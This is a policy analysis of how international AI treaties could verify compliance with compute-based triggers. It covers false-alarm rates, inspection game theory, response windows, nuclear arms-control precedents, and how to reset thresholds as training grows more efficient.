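The parties could also let evidence build up over several runs. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who agree to choose actions with set probabilities but can observe only the actions chosen. The players test whether the record of actions fits the agreement and punish permanently once it clearly doesn't. One version tests continuously and keeps the chance of ever punishing an honest player below a chosen limit, but it guards only against players who cheat in the same way every round. A second version tests the record in separate blocks and can deter any pattern of cheating, but it sets no overall limit on the chance of false punishment.

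A similar rule applied to the running example has the same weakness. Suppose the treaty ends only if the 95th-percentile trigger flags at least seven of a country's ten runs. An honest country has a 1.4% chance of that many flags, and a country that breaks the limit in every run has a 99% chance. But a country that breaks it only once has just a 3% chance of ending the treaty. Capitaine and colleagues prove their results for patient players, for whom no single round matters much, but a violator may want only one forbidden model. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If inspectors kept overestimating an honest developer's efficiency, the developer could easily collect seven flags.

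Inspectors with few visits need to be unpredictable. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover, facing a country that can count the visits. With two visits for ten periods, and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the inspector should visit in the first period with a probability of 18%. If the inspector can commit to such a random schedule, the country obeys the rules while any visits remain, but can cheat freely once they are used up. Inspectors with an annual quota under a treaty should therefore keep at least one visit in reserve until the year ends. In von Stengel's game, a visit always catches a violation in progress and never produces a false alarm, so the game fits a search for hidden equipment better than a test of capability.

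### What a flag does to a government's beliefs

Trust also depends on what each government learns from a flag or the lack of one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival is breaking the limit with every run. With a central trigger, one flag raises that estimate to 69%, and a year without a flag lowers it only to 8%. With a 95th-percentile trigger, one flag raises it to 24%, and a year without a flag lowers it to 1.6%.

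A flag from a cautious trigger is therefore only weak evidence of a violation, but a year without flags is strong evidence of compliance, provided the rival isn't choosing its run sizes to stay below the trigger. Governments may not read the results that way. Only the flags make news, so a cautious trigger could still damage trust in the agreement.

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) offers some theoretical support for accepting more false alarms to catch more violations. In its game, a sender who knows a fact makes a true or false claim about it and may set off a lie detector. A receiver then decides what to believe. The detector leads senders to tell the truth at least half the time if its true-positive rate is higher than its true-negative rate, and at most half the time if it is lower. In the running example,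 the 95th-percentile trigger has a higher true-positive rate, since it flags 90% of violations and clears 68% of compliant runs. The 50th- and 80th-percentile triggers have higher true-negative rates.

The result is a weak argument for a cautious compute trigger because its conditions don't fit:

- Every sender in the game wants the receiver to be wrong, but a compliant developer wants the inspector to know that it has complied.
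- The detector reacts to lies, whereas a compute trigger reacts to the size of the run whatever the developer claims.
- The proof requires the receiver to care equally about both kinds of mistake, and it excludes cases where one kind of sender is rare. With the error rates of the 95th-percentile trigger, it would apply only if violations were more than about 13% of runs, and in the example they are 7.9%.

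In numerical experiments, Pawlick and colleagues also found that the receiver does best when both error rates are equal, though they didn't prove this in general. In the running example, the rates are equal just above the 90th percentile, at about 20% each. The detector that makes senders most honest may therefore not be the best one for the receiver.

### Response time and the cost of monitoring

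A correct flag deters cheating only if other countries still have time to respond. Von Stengel notes that the game theorists Avenhaus and Canty had studied inspections in which timeliness matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the idea to an agreement to pause AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed work, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, so the leader would have 12 months to find out and restart.

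In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a secret advance that succeeds 3.2. A secret advance that the other side discovers in time turns into a race. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of timely discovery reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

For the countries to deter each other, monitoring must produce discoveries at an average rate of 0.383 / w a month, where w is the response window in months, so a shorter window requires a higher rate. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the assumed price, this caps the rate at about 0.056 a month. The window must then be at least 6.9 months, or the countries won't pay for enough monitoring.

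That window shrinks during the pause, even if everyone complies. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months while capability stays frozen, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster. The window falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. It drops below 6.9 months in month 19, after which the agreement is no longer worthwhile.

| Change to the example | Cooperation lasts until |
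|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries also do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

These dates depend on invented payoffs, and Gan says there is no evidence on how much countries value survival and control. The shrinking window is a more reliable result because it assumes only that compute grows while the limit stays fixed. As the window shrinks, an inspectorate that is fast enough in a treaty's first year may be too slow in its third.

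Deterring an attempt is also much easier than stopping one. At the minimum level of monitoring the model requires, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that fears an irrational rival, or a reckless company inside a rival country, would therefore want far more monitoring.

Gan also assumes that every discovery of a violation is correct, and lists false findings among the complications that could make cooperation harder. Even if false findings occurred only once every hundred months on average, a 36-month pause would have a 30% chance of at least one. If a country restarted its programme because of a false finding, its rival would have a strong reason to do the same, and the pause would collapse even though nobody had cheated.

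Critics of AI agreements argue that no agreement would be stable because a country could gain so much by defecting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) answers that stability depends on how much defecting first improves a country's chance of winning the race. A country might find it easier to suddenly leave an agreement based on verification, but it would find it harder to build a large lead before others noticed. This argument holds only if verification controls the danger that led to the agreement, and a compute trigger alone may not do that.

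### Who decides what is adequate

None of these models includes domestic politics. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. According to Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of technical calculations. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

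Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Experts can estimate how often instruments will miss a test or raise a false alarm, but politicians decide which error rates are adequate. Politicians can also exploit real uncertainty. For example, a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a country caught trying. Both sides used technical claims, but neither based its standard on the science alone.

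The efficiency estimate behind a compute trigger gives opponents of a treaty similar opportunities. They can argue that some extremely efficient developer could stay below the trigger, and no one can prove that such a developer doesn't exist. If they get the trigger based on the 99th percentile of developer efficiency instead of the 95th, fewer developers can evade it. But in the repeated game, the largest gain from cheating that the treaty can deter falls from 1.4 to 0.5, and the treaty's expected life falls from three years to less than two. A demand for more assurance can therefore wreck an agreement, whether or not the people making it intend to.

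People who already support or oppose the agreement can use flags to argue their side. In the running example, a government that wants to leave can truthfully publish a list of its rival's flagged runs, and one that wants to stay can truthfully reply that four out of five flags are false.

More information would settle some of these disputes, but countries have reasons to withhold it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work both Daley and Gan cite, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. An inspector checking a training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, or which data centres do military work. Gan's model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not this loss of security, so the burden of monitoring could be greater than the model assumes and the agreement could end sooner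 than it predicts.

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand a stricter standard, and meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI monitoring speeds up this cycle and can make agreement harder, because a system that can find a forbidden training run in the data can also work out secrets from it. A country must also consider what future systems could learn from records it hands over today.

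To slow this cycle, Daley proposes that inspectors collect data in a form that separates the answer about compliance from everything else, and that the inspected country be able to check what the inspectors kept. He also proposes that a trusted panel test claims about evasion before anyone can use them to justify new demands. The panel would use agreed assumptions and publish ranges of uncertainty. For compute triggers, it could estimate the spread in efficiency and publish it with each proposed quantile. Opponents could still ask for the 99th percentile, but they would have to admit how little evidence supports it.

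Daley draws on nuclear and biological arms control to give a plausible account of how negotiations fail. He hasn't measured the cycle in AI agreements, because there are none to study, and he doesn't claim that it always makes negotiations fail. The treaty he has in mind would also only give warning of large training runs, which requires less of each side than a limit on capability.

### What past agreements show

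The history of nuclear verification is more encouraging than the theory. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. For each type of agreement, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This evidence is limited because there were so few known attempts and any undiscovered failures would be missing from the record.

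Access also grew over time, which suggests that fear of spying need not keep shrinking it. Baker found that each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones, and they even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. A compute treaty might likewise begin with a few yes-or-no tests and add more intrusive checks if governments find the first ones safe.

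Errors usually did not end these agreements either. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections focused on the sites it had declared, and governments responded by greatly strengthening the inspections. The nuclear test limit also survived years of doubtful American accusations. Real governments seem more forgiving than the players in the repeated game, perhaps because they value an agreement for reasons beyond the behaviour it restricts, or because leaving has its own disadvantages.

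Governments may not be as forgiving of a compute trigger. Nuclear inspectors keep false alarms rare, so we can't tell from their experience how governments would react if a third of lawful training runs set off an alarm. Inspectors also missed Iraq's nuclear programme, but it was discovered before it had produced a weapon, so there was still time to act. A developer that evades a compute trigger may already have a finished model, and copies of it, by the time anyone finds out.

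## Resetting the trigger as training grows more efficient

A trigger fixed in FLOP gives less protection every month, because developers keep getting more capability from the same compute. In the running example, the 95th-percentile trigger of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP catches violations by any developer up to 6.6 times as efficient as the typical one. If the typical developer becomes three times as efficient within a year, that margin shrinks to 2.2 times.

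The table shows what happens at three growth rates taken from published estimates, if the spread between developers stays at 0.5.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Margin gone after | Quantile of the old trigger after one year | Developers able to cross the line unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 21 months | 75th | 25% |
| 6× | 13 months | 54th | 46% |
| 16× | 8 months | 22nd | 78% |

If training efficiency tripled in a year and runs stayed the same size, the trigger would miss 5.3 violations per 100 declared runs, up from 0.8. Yet the share of flags that were correct would rise from 20% to 49%, because violations would make up 23% of all runs. An inspectorate that judged the trigger by that share would conclude that it was improving.

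To stay at the 95th percentile, the trigger would have to fall to 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP after a year of 3× growth, or 2.5 × 10^24 after a year of 6× growth. European regulators have reasons to raise their threshold instead. Erben and colleagues call lowering a threshold a last resort, since a low one would cover many older models, and Heim and Koessler note that a capability may become less dangerous as society adapts to it. Under a treaty with a capability line, adaptation would be a reason to raise the line, but wherever the line was set, the trigger would still have to be adjusted as training grew more efficient.

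The extra flags from a lower threshold would add to a workload that is growing anyway. Kumar and Manning project that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26.

### Why uncertainty grows between reviews

Inspectors don't know the growth rate of training efficiency, so their estimate becomes less certain as it ages. Epoch AI's guess is 10× a year, with a standard deviation of 0.55 powers of ten. Combining that with the spread of 0.5 between developers gives a total of 0.57 after six months and 0.74 after a year. The 95th-percentile trigger would then have to fall by a factor of 25 in the first year, with a factor of 10 for the expected progress and 2.5 for the added uncertainty. Inspectors can remove much of that second factor if they test recent models at each review, but not if they only reapply last year's growth rate.

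Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to Transformers cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A jump of that size would use up the example's whole margin at once, and they caution that it might come with little warning.

Resetting the threshold may not be enough if training methods have changed. Epoch AI argues that periodic updates would work if better pre-training were the only change. Reasoning training, distillation and synthetic data have made it unclear how much capability a given amount of compute produces. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) therefore recommends regularly updating the accounting standards as well as the thresholds. For example, if a treaty started counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, inspectors would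 also have to recalculate the compute of their reference models. Otherwise, new runs would look less efficient than they were.

### Four ways to move the trigger

Scheduled reviews give developers notice, but Erben and colleagues, who suggest two reviews a year, warn that companies may time their training around them or choose what to disclose beforehand. Because large runs usually take two to six months, Erben and colleagues also want regulators to publish the range in which future thresholds will probably fall.

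A trigger that changes only at reviews also has to be set low enough to remain adequate until the next review. With 6× growth and a review every six months, it would have to start at 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP to be at the 95th percentile when the period ends. On the first day, that trigger would be at the 99th percentile and would flag two-thirds of declared runs. With yearly reviews, it would flag 88% on the first day. More frequent reviews therefore reduce false alarms as well as missed violations.

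Existing laws leave the timing mostly to officials. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when technological developments make this necessary, but Ansari notes that it contains no automatic formula. The 2023 US executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who propose a "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), praise the European arrangement because the Commission can act without full parliamentary approval. They would use capability tests to recalibrate the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler think regulators should check at least every couple of months whether the threshold needs to change.

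**An automatic reduction** would divide the trigger by an agreed factor each year, preferably in monthly steps so that developers gain little by starting a run a week early. Developers could calculate the trigger for any future date, and nobody could manipulate it once the treaty was in force. The parties would do all their bargaining beforehand, over the factor, and would probably get it wrong. If they assumed 3× and the true rate was 6×, the trigger would slip to the 85th percentile after one year and the 67th after two. If they assumed 6× and the true rate was 3×, the trigger would reach the 99th percentile after a year and flag far too many runs. Underestimating the rate would still be better than keeping a fixed trigger, because the margin would last 33 months instead of 13.

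**An index** would move the trigger with a measured quantity. Erben and colleagues consider setting a threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. That suits a regulator who wants to follow the frontier, but under a capability limit it could raise the trigger when it should fall, since the largest runs may grow while the compute needed to reach the limit shrinks. A treaty would need an index of efficiency, such as the least compute with which anyone has reached a fixed test score. Developers could keep that index high by hiding their most efficient models or having them underperform on the test. The index would also depend on a few record-holding models, so one new release could move it sharply. A developer starting a six-month run couldn't know what the trigger would be when the run ended.

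**Delegation to a technical body** lets experts weigh all this evidence as it arrives. Erben and colleagues lean towards this option because a permanent staff would build up expertise that a committee meeting only occasionally lacks. They concede that companies may face unexpected assessments and could still time their disclosures to influence the experts.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes closest to this. Its technical body proposes changes, and the director of that body may change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless approved by the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Thirty days is enough time to deal with a sudden discovery but much shorter than a large training run, so a developer could wait for an emergency reduction to expire. Either country could also veto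 a permanent reduction to protect companies that benefited from the old trigger.

The veto would do less damage if the treaty lowered the trigger automatically every month and the technical body could propose a correction in either direction after testing recent models. A deadlock would then leave the trigger roughly up to date. Automatic reductions would favour countries that want a low trigger, so the leading country might demand in return that each reduction be modest.

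Whichever method the parties choose, they need a rule for runs that have already started. A model's efficiency depends mostly on methods its developer chose at the start, so the trigger in force on that date is usually the right one. If efficiency grows 6× a year, judging a six-month run by the trigger on its last day would treat its methods as 2.4 times as efficient as they were. The run's exemption from later triggers should end if the developer changes its methods substantially, and it should expire after a few months in any case. Otherwise a developer could extend an old run indefinitely. Erben and colleagues think companies may be moving towards such continuous training.

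Mistakes in this rule matter less under a capability limit than under a ban on compute. Under a capability limit, lowering the trigger can subject a lawful run to testing, but it can't make the run unlawful. If the treaty instead bans runs above a set amount of compute, lowering that amount halfway through a run can turn a compliant developer into a violator.

### Measuring each developer's efficiency

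The parties could also reduce the uncertainty by having inspectors measure the efficiency of each developer's methods. Suppose the remaining error were 0.2 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.6. Developers would differ as much as before, but each would have its own trigger. The trigger would be 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP for a developer with a measured efficiency of 1 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for one with an efficiency of 3.

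| 95th-percentile rule | Violations caught | Compliant runs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger, spread of 0.5 | 90% | 32% | 20% |
| Individual triggers, error of 0.2 | 98% | 9% | 48% |

Ten compliant runs a year would produce about one false alarm instead of three. In the repeated game where a flag ends the treaty, the treaty could deter gains from cheating of up to 4.4 years of cooperation, up from 1.4. Five percent of developers could still cross the line unflagged, but by less than under the single trigger. A developer at the 99th percentile of true efficiency could reach 1.4 times the line, instead of more than twice.

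The measurement has to cover the methods used in a particular run, because models from the same company vary so much in efficiency that a company average would leave most of the uncertainty in place. Inspectors would need the training code, a sample of the data, an account of any teacher models and the planned post-training. They could then compare the developer's method with the reference method on small models, as they might when checking a flagged run, but using models of several sizes.

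A series of training runs using 1% in total of the compute of a run at the general trigger would cost only about $100,000 at the 2024 chip prices that Heim and Koessler used. But some methods help more at larger scales, so inspectors would have to extrapolate across a hundredfold increase in compute. If the test scores contributed an error of 0.12 and the extrapolation an independent error of 0.16, together they would come to 0.2, leaving little room for other errors. Experiments at full scale would settle the question, but Erben and colleagues call these prohibitively expensive. They ask whether the authorities could fund targeted ablation studies, in which researchers remove one technique at a time to see how much it contributed.

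Inspectors can gather evidence with fewer resources by examining finished models. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, mainly to catch false declarations. If the declarations are accurate, the developer is unusually efficient, and inspectors can lower the trigger for its next run.

A precise measurement also goes out of date sooner. With an error of 0.2, the 95th-percentile margin is only a factor of 2.1. Training efficiency growing 3× a year would use up that margin in eight months, or in five months at 6× a year. Inspectors would have to repeat the measurement for almost every large run.

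Developers have good reasons to resist having their efficiency measured. Their methods might leak, and competitors could learn from even a single efficiency figure who was ahead and by how much. The most efficient developers would also get a lower trigger if they cooperated. In the example, a developer gains from being measured only if its efficiency turns out to be below about 3.1, which is true of 86% of developers. If all of them agreed to be measured, the rest would typically be about five times as efficient as the median, and a treaty could reasonably give anyone who refused a much lower trigger. This reasoning is weaker if many ordinary developers also refuse because they don't trust the inspectors with their code.

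Disclosure might be more acceptable if developers revealed only methods that were at least six months old. Inspectors would then have to allow for half a year of unknown progress, which by the Epoch estimate would raise the error from 0.2 to about 0.34, still well below 0.5. The compromise would fail for the developers that inspectors most need to identify, those that had improved much faster than the field in those six months.

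### How low a trigger can go

Better measurement makes the trigger more accurate, but the trigger will still fall as training grows more efficient, because it is set at the compute a very efficient developer would need to cross the capability line. Eventually, ordinary researchers will use that much compute every day, and a small, undeclared facility will be able to supply it.

The first problem with lowering the trigger is the burden on research. The example's trigger would fall to 10^23 FLOP in about four and a half years with 3× growth and in less than three with 6× growth. At the same 2024 prices, a run of that size cost about $70,000, which a university group might afford. Ansari cites a study by Puri, which found that naively adjusting thresholds to stop attacks with very small AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

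In their July 2026 taxonomy, Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the threshold at which a policy stops working. They expect finding chips that are already hidden to fail before either preventing violations on monitored chips or keeping new chips from escaping monitoring. An inspector can watch a known chip however low the threshold is, but a lower threshold means looking for smaller facilities, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

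The table combines their findings with the running example. It assumes that the chips are equivalent to Nvidia H100s and run at 40% of full speed for three months.

| Chips | Outward signs | Compute in three months (FLOP) | Trigger reaches that level (3× a year) | Trigger reaches that level (6× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3.1 × 10^25 | Already below it | Already below it |
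| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket | 3.1 × 10^24 | 17 months | 11 months |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 16 | Two servers | 4.9 × 10^22 | 5.2 years | 3.2 years |

A site with 10,000 such chips draws about 10 megawatts. One researcher's satellite-image classifier found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. A search for smaller sites would also have to cover many more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

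These figures only roughly show where detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10,000-chip limit rests on a single open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. A government that deliberately hid its chips might evade them even with a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But if the parties tracked every new chip from the factory, only the limited number of chips made before the treaty could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can be traced too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

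Gains in training efficiency can undermine a limit that looks safe when the parties sign it. For example, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because they would need two years at full speed to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the same cluster could match the capability of such a run in less than three months. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring must either start broad or expand over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

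### Limiting research to slow the fall

Scher and colleagues' draft would slow efficiency gains by restricting research into more efficient chips, training across scattered sites, and ways to make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train. If such limits reduced efficiency growth from 6× to 1.5× a year, the margin in the example would last almost five years instead of 13 months, and the trigger would take more than nine years to reach the output of a 100-chip container. Nobody knows whether research limits could achieve that, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future work.

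Under the draft, inspectors would look for forbidden research mainly by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier progress. They compare the task to that of an international centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. The draft's list of approved training techniques would also help, because an unfamiliar method in a monitored run would be evidence of forbidden research.

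Restricting research is more plausible than it first sounds because there are few leading researchers, but many more people could contribute. By the same paper's estimates, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Experiments on training methods can also be small enough to need no visible facility. Better data is an important source of efficiency, but banned work on data would be hard to distinguish from ordinary work on permitted applications. AI systems may also increasingly do the research themselves. Scher and colleagues wrote that the systems of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable of advancing it much, but any government would need to check this again before relying on it. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend it here because capabilities would keep rising through better methods if only compute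 were limited.

Limits on research could also make a rival's efficiency harder to estimate. Inspectors learn about the field's progress largely from published research, and a ban would stop most publication. The draft partly compensates by letting its technical body study the code and results of monitored runs, but a secret laboratory wouldn't submit its own. If open progress slowed to 1.5× a year while a secret laboratory continued at 6×, the laboratory would be 16 times as efficient as everyone else after two years, but a 95th-percentile trigger based on the open field would allow for a factor of only 6.6.
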